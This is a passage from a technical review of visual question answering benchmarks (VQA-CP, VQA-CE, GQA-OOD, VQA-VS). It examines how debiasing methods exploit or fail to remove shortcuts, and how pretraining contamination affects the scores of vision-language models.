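The highest recent score with UpDn is 62.08%, from *BayesVQA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The method estimates how uncertain the model is about each example and uses this estimate to adjust a correction to the model's internal features during training. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) presents VDB, which reached 61.94% by training separate bias models for yes/no, number and other questions. Zhao and Jiang also list two results from 2025, 61.87% for MCD and 61.34% for MMCD. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced MMCD in *Language‑Bias‑Resilient Visual Question Answering via Adaptive Multi‑Margin Collaborative Debiasing*.

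| Method, with UpDn | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTANT (2020) | 61.72 | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 |
| MMCD (2025) | 61.34 | 88.93 | 55.68 | 48.44 |
| MCD (2025) | 61.87 | 88.01 | 53.62 | 50.44 |
| VDB (2026) | 61.94 | 89.19 | 52.63 | 50.21 |
| BayesVQA (2026) | 62.08 | 89.69 | 55.88 | 49.66 |

The best score in this table rose by 0.36 points in six years, and none of the newer methods matches MUTANT on "other" questions, those whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. Yes/no and number questions account for about nine-tenths of BayesVQA's 22-point improvement over UpDn.

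A hypothetical system that guesses yes/no and number answers from the inverted priors and leaves the rest to plain UpDn would score about 57.4%, based on the shares of question types given earlier. That is less than five points below BayesVQA. The system would need to recognise which kind of answer a question calls for, which Teney and colleagues say a simple classifier can do for over 99% of questions. Always choosing the answer that is rare in training, instead of drawing at random, would probably raise the score further.

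Neither 2026 paper follows the protocol. Both measure in-distribution accuracy on VQA v2, and neither reports results on a held-out part of VQA-CP's training data or an average over seeds with its main scores. Huang and colleagues compared settings by their accuracy on VQA-CP v2. Changing one parameter moved the score between 61.32% and 62.08%, a wider range than BayesVQA's 0.40-point lead over the next-best method in their comparison. Zhao and Jiang tried seven weights for one part of their loss and kept the one with the highest VQA-CP v2 score.

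Huang and colleagues write that their method does not harm ordinary accuracy, but they compare its 60.09% on VQA v2 only with other debiasing methods. Plain UpDn scores 63.48% in Zhao and Jiang's table. Zhao and Jiang are more open about the loss of accuracy. They note that many papers omit their VQA v2 results, and report that VDB lowers UpDn's score to 58.05%.

They also offer an explanation for the counting gains that does involve the image. In the models they examined, larger counts correspond to larger values in certain internal features. Because "2" is so common in VQA-CP's training data, it becomes overtrained and disrupts this order, so a blind model captures only part of the problem. This may well be how the bias arises, but VDB has not made UpDn better at counting in general. Its 52.63% on number questions is just 3.3 points better than random guesses from inverted priors, and its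 number accuracy on VQA v2 falls from 42.14% to 33.73%.

Gains on "other" questions are larger with LXMERT, the pretrained model. Si and colleagues raised its accuracy on them from 55.51% to 59.16% by having it shortlist answers and then check each one against the image. But they used a longer shortlist on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2, so the scores on the two datasets do not come from the same settings.

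VDB with LXMERT has the highest overall score in Zhao and Jiang's comparison, 71.72%, and scores 62.76% on "other" questions. Their own run of plain LXMERT scored 48.16% on those questions, so the gain appears to be 14.6 points. Si and colleagues list 55.51% for plain LXMERT, which would make the gain 7.3 points. Random guessing could not explain even the smaller gain, but without a held-out score it is unclear how much of it comes from better use of the image.

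## Shortcuts that the three benchmarks do not test

VQA-CP penalises models for answering from the first words of a question. A model that avoids this may still use other shortcuts, including some that depend on the image. If a photograph shows a racket and the question contains "what" and "sport", the answer is nearly always "tennis". A model that has learned only this rule will answer "tennis" to "What sport field is in the background?" even when the field is for soccer.

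A high VQA-CP score is therefore evidence of robust reasoning only if methods that remove one shortcut tend to remove others. Researchers have tested this with three later benchmarks, GQA-OOD, VQA-CE and VQA-VS, and the results mostly do not support it.

### Shortcuts that use the image

*Robust Visual Question Answering* reports that models learn biases from language more often than from images. Consistent with this, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) report in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* that a network given only the question scores 44.12% on the VQA v2 validation set, while one given only the image scores 23.70%. The image-only network scores lower because the image does not indicate whether the answer should be a colour, a number or a "yes".

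A blind model, which does not see the image, cannot detect shortcuts that combine the image with a few words of the question. It also cannot detect a shortcut that *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) found in recent tests, where the right option often matched the image better than the wrong ones did. Vision-language models that received the image and the answer options, but no question, averaged 51.57%, compared with 61.11% when they also had the question. This shortcut does not exist for free-form questions, which offer no options to compare.

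### VQA-CE: mining rules from the training data

Dancette and colleagues built VQA-CE (VQA-CounterExamples) by searching the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict answers:

1. Reduce each example to a set of items: the words in the question, the objects that a detector finds in the image, and the answer.
2. Find sets of items that occur together in at least about eight examples.
3. Turn each set that includes an answer into a rule. For example, "what", "sport", a racket and "tennis" become "what + sport + racket → tennis".
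4. Discard rules that are right less than 30% of the time. If two rules have the same conditions, keep the more accurate one, and drop a longer rule if a shorter one predicts the same answer more accurately.

This left about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects and a million use both. Several rules usually apply to the same example, and the most reliable one uses both words and objects 91.8% of the time. The tennis rule is right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it applies to and 98.97% of the 291 validation examples.

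A racket is good evidence of tennis, but Dancette and colleagues call this accurate rule a shortcut because such rules ignore word order and the positions of objects, which some questions depend on. A rule that predicts "white" when a question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow" fails when the question is about a pink snow suit.

The counterexamples are the 63,298 validation questions that match at least one rule and for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. Another 147,681 are "easy", meaning that at least one matching rule gives the right answer. The remaining 3,375 match no rule. Any model trained on VQA v2 can be tested this way without retraining, whereas VQA-CP requires retraining.

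The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row is a classifier that only applies the mined rules, and the last six methods use UpDn.

| Model | All of VQA v2 validation | Counterexamples | Easy | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 | 22.64 |
| Blind network | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 | 15.95 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 26.64 | 68.45 | 24.96 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 | 38.69 |
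| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 39.74 |
| RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 44.23 |
| Zeroed answers | 62.96 | 33.26 | 76.18 | 48.50 |
| LMH | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 52.05 |
| LfF | 63.57 | 34.27 | 76.60 | 39.49 |
| CSS with LMH | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 58.95 |
| Random images | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 55.37 |

CSS with LMH gained 19 points on VQA-CP v2 but 0.45 on the counterexamples, and it lost ten points on VQA v2 as a whole. No method gained more than half a point on the counterexamples, and some of the small gains were unstable. The gain for CSS became a loss of 0.50 when Dancette and colleagues used COCO's own object labels instead of a detector's, and the gain for random images became a loss of 0.62 on VQA v1. LMH and LfF (Learning from Failure) improved on the counterexamples in all three versions of the test, but LMH lost two to three points of overall accuracy each time. LfF gives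 more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. It was the only method to raise both counterexample and overall accuracy every time, always by less than half a point, but it did not improve UpDn's score on VQA-CP v2.

UpDn scores 30 points lower on the counterexamples than overall, but shortcuts that overrule the image may not explain the whole gap, because guessing from the question also works less well there. The earlier formula for a model that guesses when it fails to recognise something implies that UpDn answers about 35% of all validation questions from the image. If it answered the same share of the counterexamples from the image and guessed the rest, with the 11.59% success rate of blind guesses there, it would score about 42%. Less successful guessing would then account for 21 of the 30 points. The remaining points could come from mixed shortcuts or from harder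 questions, since the counterexamples include relatively few yes/no questions and many that begin with "what", "where" or "why".

Comparing a model's answers with particular rules gives more direct evidence. The rule "doing + man + surfboard + hand → surfing" applies to 55 validation questions. UpDn answered "surfing" to all of them, including the seven for which that was wrong, while the blind network gave that answer to only 23.6%. UpDn may well have learned something like this rule, but Dancette and colleagues picked it from over a million because it matched the model's answers so well, and some of the other rules they list apply to fewer than ten validation questions.

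In the first row of the table, the mined rules score 22.64% on VQA-CP v2 (the paper's text gives 22.44%), well above the blind network, so the split leaves some mixed shortcuts intact. For instance, if "tennis" is a test answer for "what sport is", a model may still learn to connect rackets with tennis from training questions with other prefixes, which would help it on the test.

### GQA-OOD: rare answers in context

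Kervadec and colleagues start from rare answers instead of rules. They sort GQA's questions into local groups, which combine a type of question with the main thing it asks about, such as the colours of roses. To find groups with uneven answers, they compute the normalised entropy

*ē* = −Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *d*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answer *i* and *d* is the number of different answers. It is 1 when all answers are equally common and falls towards 0 as one answer dominates. They keep groups below 0.9. Within each group, an answer belongs to the tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer. All others belong to the head.

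Suppose a group has 60 questions about the colour of roses, and the answer is red for 40, white for 10, pink for 6 and blue for 4. The group's normalised entropy is 0.71, so it stays in the benchmark. The average answer occurs 15 times, which puts the cutoff at 18. Red is therefore a head answer, and white, pink and blue are tail answers.

Tail accuracy is accuracy on questions whose correct answer is in the tail. Kervadec and colleagues also report the relative gap

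Δ = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy,

in per cent. They tested UpDn with several debiasing methods on 1,733 head and 1,063 tail questions. BP and LM are versions of Learned-Mixin, BP with a fixed strength for the prior and LM with a learned one.

| Model | All | Tail | Head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind network | 30.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 45.0 |
| UpDn | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
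| RUBi | 38.8 | 35.7 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| LM | 34.5 | 32.2 | 35.9 | 11.5 |
| BP | 33.1 | 30.8 | 34.5 | 12.0 |

All three debiasing methods lowered tail accuracy by 6 to 11 points. They also narrowed the gap between common and rare answers, but only because accuracy on common answers fell even more, so the gap means little without both accuracies. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's blind branch on during testing, tail accuracy returned to 42.1%. Removing the prior had therefore lowered accuracy even on rare answers, where a prior should help least.

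The contrast with VQA-CP is clearest for LM. Kervadec and colleagues list it at 52.0% on VQA-CP v2, the best score in their comparison. That figure matches published results for LMH, which adds a penalty to LM, but their GQA-OOD result is for LM without the penalty. They left the penalty out because it lowered accuracy on GQA further, so including it would not have made LM work well.

The methods also had less bias to remove than on VQA-CP, because GQA's creators had already balanced the answers in the version used for training. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) makes this point, and found that removing two kinds of bias in sequence did raise tail accuracy but slightly lowered head accuracy.

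Later results also weaken the claim that debiasing cannot help rare answers. Cho, Kim and colleagues reran some of the same methods in *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022). RUBi scored 43.37% on the tail, slightly above UpDn's 42.13%, while LMH and CSS scored 40.73% and 41.20%. With 1,063 tail questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so RUBi's gain is no more reliable than the other two methods' losses. But the two papers' tail scores for RUBi differ by nearly eight points, which sampling error alone can hardly explain, so the way a team implements the method must matter a great deal.

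A method that helps with two kinds of shortcut may do little about a third. Cho and colleagues' own method, GenB, trains a biased model to imitate the main model's answers from the question and random noise. It raised tail accuracy to 45.63% and UpDn's VQA-CP v2 score from 39.94% to 59.15%. On VQA-CE, however, it gained only 0.89 points on the counterexamples, while overall accuracy fell from 63.52% to 57.87%.

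The best evidence for a more general improvement comes from *X-GGM* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Its method adds noise to the model's internal description of objects and their relations during training, so that the model is exposed to new combinations such as brown broccoli, rather than suppressing question priors. With UpDn, it raised tail accuracy on GQA-OOD from 42.10% to 45.99%. On VQA-CP v2, accuracy on "other" questions rose from 43.95% to 52.34% while accuracy on yes/no questions barely changed, the opposite of what inverted priors would produce. In-distribution accuracy also rose, from 64.73% to 67.16%. The baseline figures are identical to those in the earlier critique of out-of-distribution testing, which used a much smaller held-out set, so the comparison is not exact. Jiang and colleagues did not test X-GGM on VQA-CE.

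Better vision may improve accuracy on rare answers more than any change to training. Kervadec and colleagues gave one model GQA's annotations of the objects instead of features from the photograph. Its accuracy stayed almost constant as answers became rarer, whereas the accuracy of ordinary models fell to about 30 points below their overall level. All the models had learned from the same training questions, with the same priors. This fits the earlier estimate that older models guess mostly because they extract too little from the image.

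### VQA-VS: nine kinds of shortcut

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* introduced VQA-VS (for "varying shortcuts"), which tests one trained model on nine shortcuts, each a different link between the answer and some feature of the question, the image or both. The dataset merges the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and divides them at random into 461,124 for training, 32,723 for validation and 164,264 for an in-distribution test. It also has nine out-of-distribution test sets, one for each shortcut, drawn from the in-distribution test.

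The features are the prefix, a keyword from the rest of the question, a key object in the image, and various combinations of these. To choose the keyword, they score each word *w* in a question with answer *a* by a form of mutual information,

MI(*w*, *a*) = log [ *f*(*w*, *a*) / ( *f*(*w*) · *f*(*a*) / *K* ) ],

where *f* counts the examples that contain a word, an answer or both, and *K* is the total number of examples. Suppose that in 100,000 questions "banana" occurs 1,000 times, "yellow" is the answer 2,000 times, and the two occur together 500 times. Chance alone would produce 20 such cases, so the score is log 25, or about 3.2. The word with the highest score becomes the keyword, and they choose the key object in the same way.

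The next steps follow GQA-OOD. Questions that share a feature form a group, and a group counts as imbalanced if its normalised entropy is below 0.9. The test set for that shortcut consists of the questions with rare answers in imbalanced groups. The table shows results for UpDn with and without LMH, averaged over four seeds.

| Shortcut from | Example | Test questions | UpDn | With LMH | Change |
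|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | "what color" | 23,816 | 32.43 | 33.36 | +0.93 |
| Keyword | "vase" | 27,730 | 45.10 | 43.97 | −1.13 |
| Two keywords | "vase", "flowers" | 14,358 | 56.06 | 54.76 | −1.30 |
| Prefix and keyword | "what color", "vase" | 17,630 | 55.29 | 53.23 | −2.06 |
| Object | a potted plant | 38,423 | 33.39 | 33.72 | +0.33 |
| Two objects | a potted plant and a vase | 42,806 | 41.31 | 41.39 | +0.08 |
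| Prefix and object | "what color", a potted plant | 27,484 | 46.45 | 46.15 | −0.30 |
| Keyword and object | "vase", a potted plant | 17,447 | 54.29 | 51.14 | −3.15 |
| All three | "what color", "vase", a potted plant | 9,249 | 56.92 | 54.97 | −1.95 |
| Ordinary test | | 164,264 | 65.20 | 56.89 | −8.31 |
| VQA-CP v2 | | | 41.57 | 52.01 | +10.44 |

LMH lowers accuracy on six of the nine sets. Its largest gain is on the prefix set, which uses the same 65 prefixes as VQA-CP, but that gain is less than a tenth of its gain on VQA-CP v2. So LMH's success on VQA-CP does not carry over to other shortcuts, and most of it disappears even for the same shortcut in a more natural test.

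Variants of LMH show how narrowly it works. The standard version learns to avoid the most likely answers for each prefix. One variant instead uses the predictions of a network given the whole question. It beat plain UpDn by 0.1 to 0.8 points on the five sets that involve keywords, but lost about a point on the prefix set. Another variant, which uses a network given only the image, scored below UpDn on all nine sets, including those based on objects. Removing a particular shortcut would therefore require identifying it first, and even then the benefit might be small.

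Suppressing priors more strongly with Liang, Hu and Zhu's LPF raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 52.07% to 55.67%, but lowered the average over the nine sets from 45.03% to 43.31%. Plain UpDn averaged 46.80% on the nine sets. BAN, which has no debiasing, beat UpDn on all nine but scored lower on VQA-CP v2.

The nine results are not independent. The authors acknowledge that their shortcuts are "slightly interdependent", but that seems too mild for some of them, since 79% of the questions in the prefix set are also in the object set. These shared questions make up about half of the object set. If LMH's gain of 0.93 points on the prefix set applied equally to them, they would add about 0.46 points to the object result, which is more than LMH's whole gain of 0.33 points on that set. The object result is therefore no evidence that LMH helps with a visual shortcut.

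Another weakness is that the choice of keyword depends on the correct answer. If a photograph shows a red banana and the question is "What color is the banana on the plate?", the word most closely tied to "red" may be "plate". The question then joins the "plate" group, even though "banana" is the word most likely to mislead a model. The keyword sets may therefore miss some cases they should contain. The paper also acknowledges that automatic selection makes errors and that the image annotations, which cover only 81 kinds of object, are not very specific.

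### Several shortcuts at once

Synthetic data allow a cleaner test, because researchers can put known shortcuts into the training set. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduces images in which a model must recognise a handwritten digit. Seven other features, such as the background colour, the texture and the digit's position, each matched the digit 70% of the time in training. In the test set, these features were unrelated to the digit.

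Some debiasing methods need labels for the bias they should remove. Shrestha and colleagues labelled one feature at a time and left the other six hidden. RUBi and two methods that reweight the training data relied less on the labelled feature but still heavily on the hidden ones. On average, a network without debiasing recognised 42.0% of the digits, compared with 38.9% for RUBi and 27.2% to 30.1% for the other two. Even with all seven features labelled, all three methods scored lower than the network without debiasing. LfF, which needs no labels, reached 56.6%.

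The ordinary network made little use of the digit's position, apparently because its design could not represent position well. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that could, the difference in accuracy between digits in their usual and unusual positions rose from 2–9 points to 11–26 points. A more capable model may therefore learn a shortcut that a weaker one does not learn.

Training against many shortcuts may work better than training against one. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading visual associations from errors that GPT-4o made on existing benchmarks. For example, an umbrella suggests rain even though the sun is out. On the original images, all 15 vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, although the same models scored 64% to 85% on other questions from the same sources. The low scores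 are partly due to how the questions were selected, most clearly for GPT-4o, which scored 15.32% on questions chosen from its own errors. Yang and colleagues also kept only associations that lowered accuracy on generated images by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max, and did not use the other 12 models for selection.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the original images raised its accuracy on associations it had not trained on from 35.2% to 45.6%. With a larger set of generated images, accuracy reached 78.4%. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to resist shortcuts in general. But the most obvious option is wrong in every SpuriVerse question, so a model could also improve by learning to avoid it, similar to the trick of giving the second-ranked answer on VQA-CP. The fine-tuned model also lost 14% on ordinary questions, which fits this explanation,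 but it may instead have given up some useful associations.

### Rare cases or inverted priors

GQA-OOD and VQA-VS select naturally rare cases for testing and, unlike VQA-CP, leave the priors in the training data unchanged. A method must therefore work despite the priors a model would normally learn, and its developers gain less from knowing how the test was made.

Models can still exploit rare-case tests, though less easily. Suppose 70% of the answers in a group are "yes" and 30% are "no". The normalised entropy is 0.88, so the group counts as imbalanced, and "no" is the tail. A model that always answers "no" scores 100% on the tail without looking at the image. It also scores zero on the head, so reporting both scores for the same trained model reveals the problem. VQA-CP's standard pair of scores can hide it because they come from two separately trained models.

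When the training data is left unchanged, low accuracy on rare cases has several possible causes. The model may prefer common answers, or it may have had too few rare examples to learn from. The VQA-VS paper varied the share of common cases in the training data while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on rare cases fell substantially as that share rose, but the number of rare examples also fell, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

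Selecting exceptions also concentrates errors. If 2% of the answers in VQA v2's validation set were wrong and all of them contradicted the mined rules, they would make up nearly 7% of VQA-CE's counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that only a minority were wrongly annotated or ambiguous. In others, the detector had made a mistake, such as labelling a scooter as a skateboard. Such a question is still fair, but it may not trigger the shortcut in a model that recognises the scooter. The VQA-VS paper argues that VQA-CE's deliberate selection is an extreme case that may not reflect reality. GQA-OOD has a different limitation, since the vocabulary of its generated questions covers only 70% of the answers in VQA v2.

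### What this implies for TDIUC and C-VQA

None of these papers tests TDIUC or C-VQA, so any conclusion about those two has to come from how they work. A random split like TDIUC's leaves every kind of shortcut intact, including mixed ones. For example, TDIUC's generated sport questions never involve equipment from more than one sport, so the rule "racket → tennis" should be right for nearly every one it applies to. Normalising the score would not reveal this shortcut, because linking each sport to its own equipment works for rare sports as well as common ones.

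C-VQA stops a shortcut from working only if the shortcut depends on the full list of words in a question. Suppose every "What sport is this?" question with the answer "skiing" is in the test set. A model can still learn from "What is the man doing?" to answer "skiing" when the image contains skis, and then answer the test questions correctly without combining concepts in a new way. How often this happens is unknown. Mining rules that predict answers from C-VQA's training set and applying them to its test set, as Dancette and colleagues did for VQA v2, would give a first estimate.

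## Using the splits with pretrained vision-language models

The distribution shift in VQA-CP and C-VQA exists only between each dataset's training set and its test set. VQA-CP's test questions are difficult because their answers don't appear with the same question prefixes in the training set. For a model trained on other data, the test set may be just a selection of VQA questions.

In the pool of ten questions, a model that guesses colours from the question's prefix scores 0% after training on the VQA-CP-style training set. If it had trained on a random sample of the whole pool, about a third of the colour answers in its training data would have been "red", and it would have scored 33% on the same test questions.

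Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text before anyone tests them on VQA-CP, and some of those collections include VQA itself.

### VQA-CP's test set without its training set

In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's vision-language model PaliGemma-3B on VQA v2's training set. They tested it on VQA v2's validation set and on nine datasets they class as out-of-distribution, including VQA-CP v2's test set, VQA-CE and AdVQA (questions that people wrote to make a model fail).

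Ordinary fine-tuning here means LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. FTP and SPD also limit how far training can move the model from its pretrained state.

| Training on VQA v2 | VQA v2 validation | VQA-CP v2 test | VQA-CE | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 54.42 | 54.29 | 30.68 | 30.46 |
| Last layer only | 78.24 | 78.48 | 61.66 | 42.90 |
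| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.29 | 86.21 | 71.73 | 49.82 |
| FTP | 81.77 | 81.41 | 64.14 | 50.99 |
| SPD | 87.39 | 87.27 | 73.52 | 50.90 |

The scores on VQA v2 and VQA-CP differ by less than half a point in every row of the table and for the two methods left out of it. By contrast, UpDn scores about 24 points lower on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2 when trained on each dataset's own training set. Because PaliGemma's priors did not change, its score of 86.21% is not evidence that it can cope with changed priors.

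Huang and colleagues list VQA-CP as their test of a shift in answers. They measure the size of each shift by the Mahalanobis distance

S = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)),

where *z* is a model's internal representation of a test image, a question or both, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those representations over VQA v2's training set. The answers do not enter the formula, so it cannot directly detect the one thing that VQA-CP was built to change.

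The mistake has little effect on their ranking of fine-tuning methods. SPD beats ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 0.80 points over the six datasets closest to VQA v2, and by 0.75 without VQA-CP. But including VQA-CP raises both methods' average scores by more than two points, which makes the models look more robust than they are.

VQA-CE suits this model better, because its questions are counterexamples to rules found in VQA v2's training set. PaliGemma scores 14.6 points lower on it than on the full validation set. But the gap was 23.7 points before fine-tuning, so it cannot come only from shortcuts learned on VQA v2. The counterexamples may be harder in general, or PaliGemma may have learned similar shortcuts in pretraining. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning did not carry over to AdVQA, whose questions were written to be difficult. Fine-tuning added 19.4 points there, compared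 with 31.9 on VQA v2.

### How many test questions were in the training data

VQA-CP v2 pools VQA v2's 443,752 training and 214,354 validation questions and re-sorts them by prefix and answer, regardless of which set they came from. About 67% of VQA-CP v2's 219,928 test questions, or roughly 148,000, should therefore come from VQA v2's training set. PaliGemma had probably trained on those exact questions, with the same photographs and answers.

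Huang and colleagues describe their nine test datasets as "not included in the training" and do not mention this overlap. Matching the questions in the two datasets would give an exact count of the overlap.

VQA-CP v2's training set also overlaps with VQA v2's validation set. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* gives this as the reason for retraining models on VQA v2.

Memorised questions probably do not explain the matching scores, though. Before fine-tuning, PaliGemma scored about the same on the two test sets. If training on a question had made the model much better at that question, its VQA-CP score should have risen above its validation score, but it did not. The simpler explanation is that VQA v2's training set contains all the common answers for each prefix. Removing the 148,000 overlapping questions would therefore reduce contamination but would not restore the shift.

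This argument assumes that the validation questions were new to the model, but one supplementary result casts some doubt on that. When Huang and colleagues trained all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the VQA v2 data, the model scored 95.80% on validation but averaged only 60.73% on the six related datasets. The validation score is surprisingly high given how often annotators disagree, so some validation questions may have leaked into training in that run.

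### Pretrained models trained on VQA-CP itself

In the original VQA-CP experiments, Agrawal and colleagues trained every model on VQA-CP's own training set. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal et al., 2022) did the same with two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF. It used two versions of ALBEF, one that chooses from a fixed list of answers and one that generates its answer word by word.

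| ALBEF version | Pretraining images | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses from a list | none | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| Chooses from a list | 4 million | 70.0 | 44.4 | 25.6 |
| Chooses from a list | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Generates | none | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| Generates | 4 million | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.8 |
| Generates | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

ViLBERT lost about 24 points. This is close to the losses of UpDn and the models from 2017, so pretraining on a few million images did not make the split obsolete. PaliGemma lost nothing because it was not trained on VQA-CP's training set, and the FRAMES-VQA results don't show how much it would lose if it were.

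ALBEF's pretraining data included captioned images from COCO and Visual Genome, which supply many of the benchmark photographs. The model had therefore probably seen many of the test photographs with captions, but it still lost at least 21.8 points. Seeing the images in pretraining seems to weaken VQA-CP as a test much less than seeing the questions and answers would.

The 2022 paper also compares these losses with that of CF-VQA, a debiasing method whose accuracy fell by only 9.9 points, from 63.5% to 53.6%. It concludes that building in a correction for language bias helps more than using a Transformer or adding pretraining data. But a small loss alone is weak support for that conclusion, because a method can raise its VQA-CP score by favouring rare training answers, as the random guesses from inverted priors showed.

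### Tests on other datasets

A researcher can avoid re-splitting by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. The 2022 paper did this with VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz, a collection of photographs and spoken questions from people with visual impairments. These are the results for the generating version of ALBEF with 14 million pretraining images:

| Tested on | Trained on VQA v2 | Trained on GQA | Trained on Visual Genome | Trained on VizWiz |
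|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.09 | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | 64.24 | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | 44.55 | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | 47.14 |

Each row is highest where the training and test data come from the same dataset. The smallest drop is 5.3 points, for a model trained on VQA v2 and tested on Visual Genome, and the largest is 41.4 points, for one trained on VizWiz and tested on GQA. No model trained on other data reaches 20% on VizWiz, where many photographs are blurred or miss the object being asked about, and 28% of the questions have no answer.

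Part of the loss might come from answers that are rare or missing in the training data. To check this, the researchers kept only test questions whose answers are common in both datasets. On GQA, the gap between training on GQA and training on VQA v2 stayed at 14.1 points. Wording seems to matter more in some cases. GQA questions use "What animal" or "What kind of animal", whereas Visual Genome has questions such as "Who is holding the Frisbee?". After training on GQA, ViLBERT's accuracy on questions with the answer "dog" was 47 points lower on Visual Genome than on GQA.

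A fixed answer list also limits how well a classifier can score on other datasets. A perfect classifier restricted to the 3,129 answers used for VQA v2 could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz. The actual classifiers scored at least 21.5 points below such ceilings, so the list accounts for only part of their shortfall. The version of ALBEF that generates answers often lost less accuracy than the classifier version when tested on another dataset. On VQA-CP it lost less only after pretraining, and the advantage was about three points.

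Generated answers are also harder to mark. "On table" counts as wrong if the annotators wrote "table". When people rather than a program judged the answers, accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points, and it usually rose more for models tested on an unfamiliar dataset. Those models still did worse than models trained on the same dataset as the test.

Such tests are closer than VQA-CP to how people use models on new data. But the photographs, wording, answers and difficulty all change together, so a low score does not show that the model relies on priors.

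### Answers learned in pretraining

Training on VQA-CP's own training set restores the shift only if the model has not already learned the test answers. LXMERT, whose VQA-CP scores are among the highest, may not meet this condition. *LXMERT* (2019) describes a pretraining stage in which the model learns to answer questions from several datasets, including VQA.

*Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33% on VQA-CP v2 with LXMERT as a new state of the art. VDB reached 71.72% with LXMERT, about ten points more than with UpDn. If these models had the usual pretraining, they had probably seen some of the test questions with their answers.

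A debiasing method could score higher than plain LXMERT without making better use of the image, even though plain LXMERT has the same advantage. Fine-tuning on VQA-CP teaches the model new priors, which may override answers it learned earlier. The debiasing method could raise the score by preserving those answers.

Some researchers have avoided the problem by pretraining their own models. Kervadec and colleagues found that LXMERT's original pretraining data contained questions from GQA's validation set, and removed them before pretraining their own copy. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) pretrained LXMERT separately for each split it examined, including VQA-CP. Because each split offers less data, it reduced the width of the model's layers from 768 to 128. Separate pretraining makes the comparison cleaner, but the results are for a smaller model than the one people use.

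This remedy is impractical for models trained on billions of examples, and impossible for outsiders when the developer does not publish the data. The 2022 paper already noted that out-of-distribution testing is hard to define for such models.

### What a zero-shot score can mean

A zero-shot score comes from a model that was not trained on the benchmark. On VQA-CP, such a score, including PaliGemma's 54.29%, is just accuracy on 219,928 questions from VQA v2.

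The same score can have different causes, depending on a model's training data. A model that never trained on VQA may have learned to answer questions about images in general. One that trained on VQA v2 is in the same position as the fine-tuned PaliGemma, and one that trained on the whole pool could have memorised the test answers.

A low zero-shot score may also reflect the format of a model's answers rather than an inability to interpret images. Huang and colleagues report that LLaVA-7B scored 3.27% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning and 72.49% after training on a tenth of the data. The model could almost certainly interpret the images before that training, but it had presumably been giving longer answers, which the marking program counts as wrong.

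Researchers can look for contamination directly when the pretraining data are public. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) looked for benchmark images in pretraining data, then checked whether the questions about those images overlapped with the text accompanying them. For 100 million images from LAION, a web-gathered collection, it reports text contamination of 65% for SEEDBench, 86% for MMBench and 96% for MME. Its most elaborate method of rewriting the questions lowered these rates to 40%, 70% and 55%. By the paper's own measure, many of the rewritten questions still overlap with the pretraining data, although it concludes that they do not appear there.

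Testing without the image is a less reliable way to detect contamination. *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023) found that GPT-3 answered 35.88% of VQA v2 questions correctly with no image, and attributed this to leaked data. Leakage is possible, but a language model can also guess that a banana is yellow without having seen the question in training, and a network trained on VQA v2 without images scores 44% by learning which answers are common.

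### Contamination in C-VQA and TDIUC

Prior training on VQA data can invalidate C-VQA even more easily than VQA-CP, because C-VQA's test depends on particular question-answer pairs being new. VQA v1 has three questions for each photograph, so its training set contains 248,349 of the 369,861 questions in C-VQA. A model trained on that set has probably seen about 67% of C-VQA's test questions. Some of the remaining questions have the same wording and answer as a training question about a different photograph, as do 32% of the test pairs in VQA v1's ordinary split. If the same rate applies here, about 78% of the pairs that C-VQA treats as new would be familiar. Training on VQA v2 causes much the same problem because VQA v2 was built by adding to VQA v1.

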